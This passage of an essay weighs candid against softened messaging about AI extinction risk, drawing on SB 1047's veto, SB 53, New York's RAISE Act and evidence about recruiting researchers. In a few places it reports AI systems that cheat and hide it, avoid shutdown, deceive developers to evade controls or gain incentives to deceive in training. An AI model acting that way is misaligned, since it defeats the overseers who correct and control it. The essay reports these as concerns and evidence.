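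If the guests assumed that no official would take extinction seriously, they were wrong about at least one. The dinner also illustrates how softened messaging can waste a meeting, since they spent part of it on a danger that the official considered minor.

Soares's story gives much less support to the idea that softened messaging destroys trust. Soares didn't report that the official thought less of the guests. The official heard a mild concern and volunteered a graver one, which is roughly what a defender of the gradual approach would hope for. He already held that view, so nobody had persuaded him by being blunt. Shlegeris took the story as evidence about which concerns go over well, not how to express them. Some people had told Soares that officials probably just say what they think their supporters want to hear. If so, the official may have been adjusting his message to his audience too.

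### What SB 1047 required

The main disputed case is SB 1047, the California bill that Soares's friends helped draft. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, presented it as a "commonsense measure" that would write large AI companies' existing commitments into law, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. Before training one, a developer would have to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely and write a safety protocol that included tests. The developer could not release the model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or help cause a critical harm. From 2026, an outside auditor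 would check compliance every year. The developer would have to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

The bill defined critical harm in four parts:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
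- other grave harms of comparable severity

The third part comes closest to loss of control. The bill also counted it as a safety incident if a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) escaped, or if a model acted on its own in a way that made a critical harm more likely. Yet the only specific threats in the opening findings, where legislatures explain why a law is needed, were weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. The findings warned about AI "not properly subject to human controls" but never mentioned extinction, so a legislator who read them wouldn't have guessed that some of the bill's supporters thought AI might kill everyone.

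Soares summarized the bill as a demand for annual safety reports, which leaves out its shutdown requirement and its ban on unreasonably risky releases. The request therefore matched the fear more closely than he suggested, though not completely. The ban applied to release and other use, but not to training or reasonable testing, and the developer would make the first judgment about the risk. Someone who expected the model to kill everyone would also probably have chosen higher penalties. If a violation caused death or injury, or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum would be $10 million and then $30 million, plus any damages.

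### Why the veto fits both views

The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. One of the friends who had worked on it told Soares that the veto proved his advice wrong, because the bill had been slightly too controversial and a more diluted version might have become law. Soares thought the problem was that politicians hadn't understood what the bill was for.

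Shlegeris agreed with the friend about the bill's chances. A more restrictive bill would have been easier to attack, and fewer people would have agreed that it was a step in the right direction. He asked who would have switched to supporting the bill because it was stronger. The AI companies and venture capitalists who had lobbied against it, and who he thought had probably persuaded Newsom, surely wouldn't have.

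Soares replied that he had wanted a bill explicitly focused on extinction, rather than the same bill with a few more restrictions. It would have described extinction as a looming danger that scientists and industry leaders had warned about, and contained measures that fitted the danger. He then conceded most of Shlegeris's point. He remembered telling the drafters that his version would be *less* likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he added that this memory could be hindsight bias.

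In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this might give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a risky setting.

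This gives Soares's side some support. If the main danger is superintelligence, there is a good reason to regulate the largest models first, because building it will probably take enormous computing power. It also matters little whether a superintelligent system is officially assigned only basic tasks. The findings hadn't explained any of this. Newsom judged the bill by how people might use AI, and by that standard a model's size does look like a crude test.

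But Newsom also wrote that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science", and he boasted that he had just signed more than a dozen bills about "specific, known risks." A bill about human extinction would have had more trouble meeting that demand than one about cyberattacks. He agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he rejected this bill's way of preventing one and worried about its effect on innovation, which is much closer to the friend's account.

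Neither reading accounts for the lobbying. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, reported strong resistance to the bill from many people in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI. If the companies' opposition led to the veto, Newsom's stated reasons don't reveal much, and changing the findings might not have mattered.

Timing also complicates the case. A commenter who had worked on an AI report, mostly written in 2023, recalled fierce resistance behind the scenes to printing the word "extinction", or even "AGI". By 2025, the commenter thought honesty and effectiveness no longer conflicted. Soares's friend similarly argued that even if blunt messages worked in 2025, they might not have worked two years earlier.

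The remaining disagreement is about how the bill affected later debate. On the day of the veto, its sponsoring organizations, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, credited it in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) with bringing AI safety to the "forefront of a national movement." Newsom himself wrote that it had "magnified the conversation" about threats from AI.

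Soares thought the bill's effect was between neutral and quite bad. He suspected that it had helped turn Ted Cruz and JD Vance against regulation, and had hardened the opposition of Democrats such as Newsom and Nancy Pelosi. He also thought it had implied that nobody could mention extinction and be taken seriously, and that annual reports would more or less solve the problem. The complaint about annual reports resembles Christiano's worry that the name "responsible scaling" might reassure people too much. But Soares admitted that the amount of damage depends on which later events one blames on the bill.

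### What the later laws add

Exactly one year after the veto, Newsom signed another bill by Wiener, SB 53. The Center for AI Safety, whose sister organization had sponsored the vetoed bill, called the new one the "weaker sequel" in *AISN #63*. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risk, and to report serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. It doesn't ban risky releases or require a shutdown switch or an outside audit.

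The sequel is more candid in one respect, though. Its findings, as archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control" as possible catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident can involve a model giving expert help with a weapon, committing serious crimes without meaningful human supervision, or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user." Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly increases catastrophic risk.

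New York's RAISE Act took a similar course. State Senator Andrew Gounardes promoted it with a comparison to cars, asking whether parents would let a child ride without a seatbelt or airbags (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, 2025). His co-sponsor, Bores, wrote in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom* that a majority of Republicans and nearly every Democrat voted for it. After the governor signed it in December 2025, the sponsors' announcement made its case first with bioweapons and automated crime (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025). It mentioned loss of control a paragraph later, in a quotation from an international panel of experts.

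In early 2026, lawmakers passed changes the governor had negotiated. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's definition of catastrophic risk. It mentions loss of control in its definition of a safety incident but not in its findings. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, reports that the changes cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths, so a company now faces up to $1 million the first time it breaks the law and up to $3 million after that. The law takes effect in January 2027.

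These laws are good evidence for the friend's narrower claim. A weaker bill passed in California, and the same governor signed it. The laws also fit the broader hope behind the gradual approach, since loss of control is now a legal category in two large states and companies will have to report on it.

But SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047 in what it requires, not in how it describes the danger. The friend argued that dilution might have saved SB 1047, while Soares argued that the bill should have been franker about why it was needed. A bill can be both milder and franker, and SB 53 is a small example. Its passage suggests that naming loss of control was not what made SB 1047 unacceptable, but doesn't show whether naming extinction would have.

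Other things changed between the two bills. AI systems improved, and an expert group advised Newsom on frontier AI, giving him the kind of evidence he had asked for. Shlegeris thought better AI was almost the only reason officials had become more receptive. Soares gave much of the credit to people who had spent two years presenting officials with blunt arguments and demonstrations. Either explanation could account for a governor signing a bill in 2025 that he might have vetoed in 2024, without the mild wording of the earlier bill playing a part.

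The RAISE Act was mildly worded too, yet its sponsors said that technology lobbyists and venture capitalists had spent millions of dollars to defeat or weaken it. The two laws also do little about the danger Soares has in mind, since a company can comply fully with both and still try to build superintelligence. Neither law mentions extinction, and both set the threshold for a catastrophe at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries, so an accident that killed 60 people would fall into the same category as one that killed eight billion.

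### The cost of false alarms

Candid messaging can also lose trust. Some people who share MIRI's fear wish it would sound less certain, because they think most listeners find near-certain doom crazy and defending it takes a very long argument. They think it would be easier, and frightening enough, to say that experts disagree about whether superintelligence would kill everyone, so nobody can be confident that building it is safe. But MIRI's leaders *are* nearly certain. If they told a senator "we're really not sure", they would be protecting their credibility by misrepresenting what they think, which they criticize others for doing.

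Speakers could report the disagreement among experts and then give their own view. Shlegeris recommended something similar for conversations about AI doom, saying people should state their concerns plainly while showing that they know which parts are contentious. For example, he treats "AI is a huge deal" as easier to accept than the idea that an AI might want to take our stuff. He finds it annoying when people treat a disputed claim as obvious, which a critic once accused him of doing in a talk. Soares agreed that speakers shouldn't condescend or pretend to find something obvious when they don't.

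Giving a number can make the problem worse. A machine learning researcher who opposed making AI extinction risk a global priority compared AI forecasters to paleontologists trying to work out the color of an extinct dinosaur. With so little evidence, an honest paleontologist would admit to not knowing. Polling colleagues for probabilities would make the answer look more scientific without making it any better. If Dana tells the senator that the chance of extinction is 60%, he may reasonably ask where the 60 came from. The figure is her degree of belief, not a measurement, and she'd do well to tell him so.

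Failed forecasts can also damage credibility. The official at Soares's dinner thought that superintelligence might start wiping people out in as little as three years, which would be late 2027. "As little as" allows for much longer, but a senator who hears the warning from Dana will remember three years, and if nothing has happened by 2028, he may take her next warning less seriously.

Soares's central claim has no date. Nobody can refute the title of his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, until someone builds superintelligence. But the public may lose track of that condition and see each powerful new model that doesn't kill anyone as another false alarm, even if nobody told them that model would be deadly. Advocates also can't gain credibility by being right about extinction, since nobody would be alive to credit them.

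Advocates can earn some trust in the meantime by making smaller predictions. Someone who expects advanced AI to escape human control should also expect earlier systems to show signs of deception or resistance. Soares said that reports of AI systems that cheat and hide it, or that sometimes avoid being shut down, were persuading officials at least as much as the growth in AI's abilities was. So Dana has a good reason to talk about current systems, provided she explains what she thinks they are evidence of.

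Public tolerance for alarming messages can also shrink. One of Soares's readers argued that Greta Thunberg's "How dare you" speech had an impact in 2019 but would no longer be possible, and warned that the chance to speak bluntly about AI might disappear in the same way. Another reader, a college graduate who had followed the subject since the 2023 extinction letter, thought that people can only take so many dire warnings before they feel overwhelmed or stop caring, and suggested starting with job losses and deepfakes. The PauseAI organizer replied by describing a year of trying much the same thing, and the reader was partly persuaded.

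Politicians' limited attention is a problem for people with other concerns about AI too. The researcher with the dinosaur comparison said that politicians remember only a few items from any meeting, and will certainly remember extinction if it comes up. They might then forget a warning that banks shouldn't use biased models for mortgage decisions. Soares's complaint about wasted meetings is the same argument with the priorities reversed, so it can't settle which danger deserves the meeting. It only gives Dana a reason to spend the time on whichever danger she thinks matters most.

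### The complaint about shifting claims

Sceptics also complain that advocates switch between a modest claim and an extreme one. Another machine learning researcher said that when he explained why he didn't worry much about extinction, the other person would typically bring up different harms, very bad but survivable, and wrongly imply that he was denying those too. A colleague of his had noticed a second kind of switch, from an AI that pursues its own goals to a human organization that misuses a powerful AI.

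Philosophers call this a motte-and-bailey argument, after a type of medieval castle. The bailey was a pleasant courtyard that was hard to defend, and the motte was a cramped tower that was easy to defend. People retreated to the tower when attackers came and returned to the courtyard afterwards. Here the bailey is "AI will probably kill everyone" and the motte is "AI could do serious harm."

The complaint applies to candid speakers as well as cautious ones, since someone who loudly predicts extinction can also retreat to warning about cyberattacks when a sceptic asks hard questions. Still, softened messaging makes the switch easier, because vague phrases such as "extreme risks" or "catastrophic harm" cover both claims. Soares objected to such phrases for much the same reason. Like the sceptics, he wants speakers to pick a claim and defend it, though he disagrees with them about almost everything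 else.

People can switch topics in good faith. Dana may sincerely believe both claims, and some evidence bears on both, since a model that evades its developer's controls is worrying whether it could kill 50 people or everyone. But she can separate the claims at the start by telling the senator that she thinks terrorists could use AI to build a weapon, that she also thinks AI is more likely than not to kill everyone by itself, and that he can accept the first claim without the second. If he then rejects the second, she can't defend it by pointing to the terrorists.

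## The objection that softened messaging attracts the wrong recruits

The graduate student who heard Dana's talk on stop signs thought AI safety would make a decent thesis. Suppose he writes one, joins a car company and spends ten years improving cars' vision systems for bad weather. That is useful work, and Dana can say she brought him into AI safety. But she cares about AI safety because she thinks AI will probably kill everyone, and he has never worked on preventing that.

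Critics make three claims about the recruits that softened messaging attracts. The first is that some people come to work on robustness and stay with it. The second is that some researchers change only the label on their work. The third is that a speaker who persuades people with something other than good reasons will tend to attract people who are bad at reasoning.

### People who come for robustness and stay

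In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* (2022), Gates and Burns asked machine learning researchers to rate some introductions to AI safety, and the researchers tended to prefer the technical ones. A commenter pointed out that some of the favorites were less direct about existential risk. The commenter thought gentler introductions might persuade more people, but worried that those people might end up working on "topics that are less relevant for existential safety."

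Dana's talk gave the student a good reason to improve how cars read signs, but no reason to do anything else afterwards. He might even conclude that AI safety is going well, since engineers keep finding faults and fixing them. One advocate explains AI risk to engineers mainly through the failures of current systems. A reader objected, asking why people wouldn't fix them along the way, long before those failures could kill everyone. The reader thought any answer would have to involve AI systems with the wrong goals, the subject the gentler pitch puts off.

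The advocate had met almost no resistance from engineers, and said that many of them worked out the larger danger for themselves. Another reader also found that people agreed easily, but as far as the reader could tell, none had changed what they did, apart from some who were already involved in effective altruism. The reader still thought it useful for listeners to be glad that *someone* is working on the problem, because that is how a subject becomes mainstream, even if it doesn't add any researchers.

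The engineers' failure is slightly different from that of the student, who changed his career but picked the wrong problem by Dana's standards. The engineers agreed with everything and went back to work. More candid conversations often end the same way. In early 2022, an interviewer presented 97 researchers with two of the main arguments about advanced AI, including the argument that a highly intelligent system would have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Five or six months later, 51% of those who answered a follow-up said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 15% said it had led them to do anything new at work. So if Dana's listeners agree with her and then do nothing, the stop signs may not be the cause.

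### Old research with a new label

The best testimony about relabeling comes from Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in Germany and later the head of the AI safety organization Apollo Research. *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022) describes his conversations with between 100 and 200 people, mostly other PhD students. Many asked how they could contribute, but often they mainly wanted to make their existing topic "sound more like AI safety" and were less interested in changing their research much. Some wanted credit for working on safety and began to rationalize how their existing projects were related to it. Hobbhahn admitted that he had done this too.

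He thought it was understandable. A PhD student needs publications and citations, and AI safety was a small field that many academics didn't consider serious. Moving into it could hurt a career, whereas adding a sentence about safety to a paper's introduction has no downside.

Softened messaging makes it easier for researchers to relabel their existing work as AI safety. If Dana tells researchers that AI safety is about robustness, anyone who already works on robustness can call themselves a safety researcher. They would at least have to explain how their work on snowy signs helps if she told them it's about stopping AI from killing everyone. Hobbhahn usually opened with technical problems and didn't mention extinction unless someone asked, so most of the relabeling he saw probably followed a fairly soft pitch. He didn't say whether people who heard about extinction relabeled their work any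 less.

Some apparent relabeling reflects a disagreement about what "AI safety" means. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that some researchers and organizations restrict the field, openly or in practice, to catastrophic risks from future systems. Someone who uses the term more broadly can call work on recognizing snow-covered signs AI safety without misrepresenting it. Hobbhahn met academics who thought AI safety meant fairness, self-driving cars or medical AI, and he agreed that these fit a very wide definition. The complaint about credit applies only to people who know their listeners have the narrow meaning in mind.

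Companies can also gain from the safety label. *Safetywashing* (2024) describes how developers present ordinary improvements in a model's abilities as progress on safety, because scores on many safety tests rise as models become more capable. It also describes "safety by association", where people assume that research is about safety because a safety team or famous safety researcher produced it. The paper recommends reporting how closely a safety test tracks general ability, and claiming progress on safety only when a model's score rises more than its general ability would predict. A recruiter could similarly ask the student whether the car company would have paid for the work anyway.

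People can also drift away from the original danger without wanting credit for anything. A commenter with experience of AI research said this usually starts when a researcher decides that alignment might be important and looks for an experiment. Nobody can test the long-term harm directly, so the researcher tests something like it on a small model, publishes the result, and mentions the long-term harm to explain why the experiment matters. The commenter compared this to psychologists who set out to understand the mind and end up studying 20 undergraduates because that was what they could afford. The commenter added that the habit spreads to AI companies, where a "long-term safety research" team may work mostly on toy problems.

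Sometimes the field changes while a researcher keeps working on the same topic. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, grew partly out of the problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a history of the field built from a table of documented events, a search for papers on the method found 25 from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025, by which time it was standard practice in machine learning. Someone who took it up as safety research in 2021 could be doing ordinary product development today without having changed topic.

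### Whether a pitch attracts poor reasoners

Suppose 100 careful thinkers and 100 careless ones hear a pitch. If it persuades people with good reasons, it might win over 20 from each group. If it relies on the speaker's prestige, it might win over 5 careful people and 35 careless ones. Both pitches bring in 40 recruits, but in the second case only one in eight is careful. These numbers are invented, and no comparison of real recruits supports the argument. Still, the argument gives a field that depends on good judgment a reason to care about how it persuades people as well as how many.

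The argument doesn't obviously apply to Dana's talk. She gave good reasons for making cars better at reading signs, and a careful listener could rightly accept them. The argument is stronger if she hopes the talk will lead people to work on loss of control, because nothing in it supports that step. A careful student will keep working on sign reading, and one who switches to preventing an AI takeover has either done extra reading or made a leap the talk didn't justify. So the listeners who do what Dana secretly wants may include too many careless ones.

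A candid pitch can also attract the wrong recruits. Fear persuades some people whether or not the argument is good, and a talk about everyone dying may attract people who are easily alarmed or who want to save the world. Once most people in a group believe that AI will probably kill everyone, newcomers can win approval by agreeing, and those with doubts may decide to work elsewhere. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warned that tying AI safety to existential risk may exclude committed researchers, some of whom may be the careful ones.

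The choice of pitch probably also affects the political mix of the people who respond. A commenter on Hobbhahn's post, who had discussed AI safety with about 30 to 50 faculty members over six years, found that left-leaning academics often responded more to algorithmic bias and unemployment, and libertarians to censorship and military uses of AI. Conservatives were often surprisingly interested in extinction, which the commenter attributed to a sense that civilization is fragile. If that is right, a speaker who talks only about bias will recruit mostly from the left, and one who talks only about extinction may lose some of those recruits.

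Candid pitches may also look better than they are, because they do well with people who need little persuading. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, an analysis of the interviews from early 2022, found that researchers who had already heard of AI safety were somewhat more sympathetic to the arguments about risk. It also found weaker evidence that the interviews had more lasting effects on newcomers. A recruiter who counts only the people who agree could easily overlook those newcomers.

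### How many recruits would have to move on

A softened pitch could lose most of its recruits to other topics and still lead more people to work on loss of control than a candid one, if it attracts enough recruits. Suppose Dana can give either talk to 1,000 people. The candid talk interests 5% of them, or 50 people, and 40% of those, or 20 people, go on to work on loss of control. The softened talk interests 20%, or 200 people, so it matches the candid talk only if at least 10% of them later move to loss of control.

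The softened talk reaches four times as many people as the candid talk, so it needs only a quarter of the success rate to match its results. If only 4% of the softened talk's recruits move on by themselves, it produces 8 people, clearly fewer than the candid talk.

But Dana can talk to her recruits again. Suppose she invites all 200 to a second conversation, where she says she expects AI to kill everyone and explains why better sign-reading won't prevent it. Of those who come, 20% then switch to loss of control, compared with 4% of those who stay away, the same rate as before.

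| What Dana does | People interested | People who come back | People who end up on loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid talk | 50 | – | 20 |
| Softened talk only | 200 | – | 8 |
| Softened talk, then a candid conversation | 200 | 20 | about 11 |
| Softened talk, then a candid conversation | 200 | 75 | 20 |
| Softened talk, then a candid conversation | 200 | 100 | 24 |

The softened talk therefore does better if more than 75 of the 200 come back. That is a lot of people, and Dana has to plan for it from the start. She also has to hold the conversation early, because Hobbhahn found that PhD students had often committed to a research path and couldn't easily leave it. A student three years into a thesis on snowy signs may agree with everything Dana says and still finish the thesis, or he may ask why she didn't tell him this three years ago.

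Real figures suggest that 40% is generous. Arkose, a nonprofit that closed in 2025 for lack of funding, emailed machine learning professionals to offer them calls introducing existential and catastrophic risks from AI. About 2.3% responded. Between December 2023 and June 2025 it held calls with 311 people. Just over half gave feedback straight afterwards, and 78% of those said the call had sped up their involvement in AI safety. Even if the call did nothing for those who gave no feedback, that is about 40% of everyone who had a call.

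But earlier feedback from 115 people suggests that Arkose's calls more often sped people up than redirected them. The most common answer was that the call had brought their involvement forward by one to three months, and only three people reported a significant change of trajectory. Many may not have needed a change of direction, because Arkose chose people it thought would benefit and helped some who already planned to enter the field. A cold email also differs from a talk.

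Only 4% of the people Arkose spoke to had more than one call. The other 96% didn't necessarily refuse a second one, and Arkose kept in touch with many of them in other ways, such as by checking on goals they had set. Still, the low figure is a reason not to assume that a second conversation will happen.

### Supporters who want the same policy

PauseAI wanted supporters more than researchers, and its organizer had a worse result than any in the table. The plan was to recruit people through art and copyright, but PauseAI's material got no response from the group of 80,000 artists, so there were no second conversations. Most of the 80,000 may not have seen the material, so this isn't a 0% success rate in the sense of Dana's example. But a softened pitch only has an advantage if it attracts more people, and this one didn't.

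In the same 2025 account, the organizer gave a second reason for abandoning the plan. Even if the copyright campaigns had built some momentum, it would have been "pointed in the wrong direction." The organizer concluded that PauseAI's signs and speeches should explain what current events had to do with extinction, not that the group should ignore those events.

PauseAI US, the movement's American organization, has described itself differently, as a coalition of people who want to pause advanced AI training for any reason. Its members included artists worried about copyright and their jobs, actors worried about digital copies of themselves, climate activists, and campaigners against deepfakes. Most of the movement's leaders feared extinction above all, and the organization's spokesperson said so in the same description. Members didn't have to hide their motives, because a pause would help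 with all of these concerns.

Much of the objection about recruits doesn't apply to a coalition like this, because an artist who asks a senator for a pause adds as much pressure as someone who fears extinction. The student's reasons matter more because they affect what he chooses to work on every day.

If AI companies agreed to pay artists for their work, the artists would have less reason to campaign for a pause. A forum commenter compared the two camps opposing AI to opponents of a coal plant, some of whom want to cut emissions while others want to save the view from their windows. If the company moves the plant to another valley, the second group no longer has a reason to object. The commenter thought that the environmentalists would be foolish not to support the locals anyway, since delays and lawsuits might stop the project. Similarly, even if the artists later accepted a deal, people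 who fear extinction would have gained some allies for a few years, which might be enough.

### When the motive matters

Defenders of softened messaging can reply that the student's work may reduce the risk from powerful AI even if he has never thought about that risk. Hobbhahn found the academic literature on robustness and interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) richer than he had expected. It often wasn't exactly what AI safety researchers were looking for but was close enough to be "really helpful", and sometimes it was just what he needed. He could use the results whether or not the researchers who produced them shared his worries.

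In the LessWrong discussion of *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, one participant said "a pretty important crux" was how much researchers need to think in terms of existential risk to make useful progress on alignment. If they don't need to do so much, softened messaging can benefit the field by recruiting thousands of people, but if they do, most of those recruits won't make useful progress.

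Dana's example gives a rough estimate of this. Suppose everyone who takes an interest but doesn't move to loss of control does new robustness work instead. The candid talk then produces 20 people on loss of control and 30 on robustness, while the softened talk without any follow-up produces 8 and 192. The softened talk is better if one person on robustness reduces extinction risk at least 7% as much as one person on loss of control. If half of the robustness recruits only relabeled their existing work, the threshold doubles to about 15%. Neither threshold is very high, but the calculation leaves out any harm the robustness recruits might do, such as using up grants or persuading officials that the problem is being handled well.

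The figure will depend on the kind of robustness work. A car company needs a vision system that rarely makes mistakes on ordinary roads, and it can stop improving the system once crashes are rare enough. Someone who fears loss of control needs more, because a powerful AI system may learn to exploit even rare mistakes in the network that scores it. Techniques for the first problem may help with the second, but the student has no reason to find out, and he will probably consider his work finished at about the point where Dana thinks her problem starts.

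A researcher's motive matters most when they choose their next project. Dana could influence that choice without persuading the student of the larger danger, by offering a problem that is useful for both cars and powerful AI. Hobbhahn did something like this when he suggested that people who worked on neural networks try interpretability. This works as long as somebody who understands the larger danger keeps choosing the problems, so the field still needs some recruits who have heard the candid warning.

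### What researchers work on and how they got there

If softened messaging had filled the field with people like the student, we would expect to see a lot of robustness research, and we do see it in peer-reviewed papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers on AI safety and sorted them by the type of risk they addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabeled or corrupted data. The smallest dealt with what they called undesirable behavior, including whether an AI system would let people correct it, which is one of the topics closest to loss of control.

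Their method made this result more likely. They searched for papers with words such as "safe", "robust" and "align", so they were bound to find robustness research. They stopped searching in November 2023 and left out forum posts and most unpublished papers, where much of the work on loss of control appears. Many of the researchers whose papers they reviewed had probably never heard a pitch for AI safety, and were doing reliability engineering that would have existed without one.

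The event table behind *A Genealogy of AI Safety* gives a different picture. Of its 82 events from 2024 to mid-2026, excluding grants, 12 are on interpretability, 12 on testing models for dangerous abilities and other problems, and 9 on robustness. Philosophical foundations and strategy fell from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60%. The 67% figure comes from only nine events, and the author warns that the counts partly reflect search effort. Still, they suggest that the best-known parts of the field have moved toward experiments without becoming ordinary safety engineering of the kind done for cars.

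Neither count records what first attracted people. The closest recent evidence comes from MATS, a research fellowship that advertises itself fairly candidly as a way to work on "reducing risks from unaligned AI." In an advertisement for an earlier round, MATS reported that 80% of the fellows who finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, about twice the rate for Dana's candid talk. But MATS is very selective. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 round, and about 120 got offers. Its alumni had already decided to apply, and mentors then chose the most promising applicants, so the 80% is weak evidence of how a candid pitch affects an ordinary audience.

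MATS (2026) analyzed a 2025 survey of 123 alumni and listed what they thought they had gained from the program. Improved research or technical skill came first, with 32 mentions, and a stronger résumé came second, with 30. These answers don't establish why the alumni applied, but they show that a candid program can also offer career benefits, which may be part of why some people join.

The message is also only one of the things that determine where people end up. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports on 13 professionals, averaging 15 years' experience, who called the move into AI safety the most complicated career change they had ever made. If people already trying to enter the field struggle to find a place, some of Dana's recruits will keep working on stop signs because a car company offered them a job and nobody in AI safety did.

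A few people have gone further than their first interest would suggest. Hobbhahn said he knew people who had entered AI safety because of conversations with him, which he usually began with technical problems. Dario Amodei went from worrying about faulty speech recognizers to running a company that warns about far worse failures, though he also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky along the way.

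## The reply that the message suited the audience

People who open with technical problems don't usually think they are hiding anything. They think anyone explaining a difficult subject has to start from what the listener knows and cares about. Some of their arguments would excuse Dana for putting stop signs first, but none would excuse her for telling the senator that extinction is a remote possibility, because she doesn't believe that.

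### Starting with failures that engineers know

The advocate who explains AI risk to engineers through the failures of current systems described his method in 2022. Many of his listeners work on systems where a fault could kill people. He tells them about AI that exploits loopholes in its instructions or breaks on unusual inputs, how hard such systems are to test, and companies that race each other. He adds only at the end that the same problems in much more powerful systems could have "potentially catastrophic consequences."

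If the conversation continues, he brings up the objections himself. He might say that some people aren't worried because they think nobody would be stupid enough to deploy a very powerful system without safeguards. The engineers tend to answer that they have seen this kind of thing happen before, and it ended badly. He thinks that by then they can tell he isn't a crank, because he began with problems nobody disputes and gave the case against his own view before the case for it.

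This is a defence of putting the mild topic first. An engineer who has watched a system find a surprising shortcut can easily imagine a more powerful system doing something worse, whereas a listener who starts with superintelligence has to accept several strange ideas before reaching one they can check.

One of the advocate's readers compared this to the case of a blogger who had warned that ultrasonic humidifiers fill the air with harmful particles and got hostile reactions. The hostility stopped after the blogger rewrote the post to begin with concessions and to say that peer-reviewed papers considered the harm possible. But both versions contained the warning, so the story supports changing the order and tone, not leaving out the danger.

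The advocate was relying on memory and called his evidence anecdotal. He recalled real resistance only when he led with long-term risks, or when listeners already connected the subject with effective altruism or Yudkowsky. Those listeners might have rejected any version of the argument.

His method also depends on finishing the talk. Dana gave much the same talk but stopped a minute early. This defence would have covered her if she had added one more sentence, although "potentially catastrophic" might still have left the student unsure whether she meant a plane crash or the end of humanity.

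Some campaigners now make a similar case for starting with the public's everyday worries. John Sherman, who spent decades in television and video production, said in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) that extinction is his main concern but "we have to take side roads to get to the destination." He wants campaigners to seek out people who worry about their children or a new data center.

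Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, feared that a movement that took up everyone's concerns would end up dropping extinction. For Dana, that would mean never reaching the last part of the talk. Alex McCoy, who works on building a left-wing coalition at the advocacy group Humans First, thought that Congress would pass AI laws anyway and that the organized groups that showed up would shape them. He may be right, but that is a reason to join a coalition, and it doesn't make Dana any more likely to reach the last part of the talk. Sherman has at least told a reporter where he means his side issues to lead.

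### Explaining instead of convincing

Hobbhahn preferred a technical opening because it gave academics something they could use. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, he recommended suggesting safety problems close to the listener's research. For example, someone who trains systems through rewards could study how to design better rewards. He also recommended sending papers, because the PhD students and postdocs he met tended not to take blog posts seriously.

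He generally left extinction out unless someone asked about it. When he used it to explain why the subject mattered, people suspected him of Pascal's mugging or of wanting attention, which he thought was understandable. He said he would be sceptical himself if someone told him that nuclear power plants or too much fertilizer would drive civilization extinct, because he couldn't imagine in any detail how that would happen. People who have never heard how AI could kill everyone are in the same position.

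That is a better reason for caution than fear of ridicule, because it concerns what the listener has good grounds to believe. But it is a reason to explain *how* AI could cause extinction before claiming that it might, and Dana's talk on stop signs doesn't do that. Hobbhahn's suggested pitches come much closer. One was that AI systems may have an incentive to deceive people once they can tell they are in training. He also suggested asking listeners to consider how good GPT-3, a 2020 language model, already was, then to imagine a similar system ten years later that nobody understood or could control. He found that this was usually enough to make people think someone should work on the problem. A student who heard it would know that AI safety had something to do with losing control of powerful systems, even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

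Hobbhahn had also changed his aim from convincing people to explaining why *some people* work on AI safety and letting listeners draw their own conclusions. Trying to convince people had made most conversations feel like failures and left him less willing to engage with criticism. He compared being the target of persuasion to having someone try to sell you a fake Gucci bag.

His approach justifies *staying silent* about extinction, as long as the speaker answers when asked. That condition wouldn't have helped Dana's student, who didn't know there was anything to ask about. If Hobbhahn wanted to explain why some people work on AI safety, a full explanation would include that some of them expect AI to kill everyone. He could report this without trying to persuade anybody, and curious listeners would then know what to ask.

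### Leaving the conclusion to the listener

In the LessWrong discussion of which AI safety introductions researchers preferred, one participant gave a moral argument for starting gently. A speaker can present ideas that fit what a researcher already believes but have implications the researcher hasn't considered. A few months later, the researcher may be readier to hear about existential risk, or may have reinvented the arguments for it. The participant thought this was more honest than pushing people to accept a conclusion, because only suggesting a topic leaves listeners room to find that the speaker is wrong.

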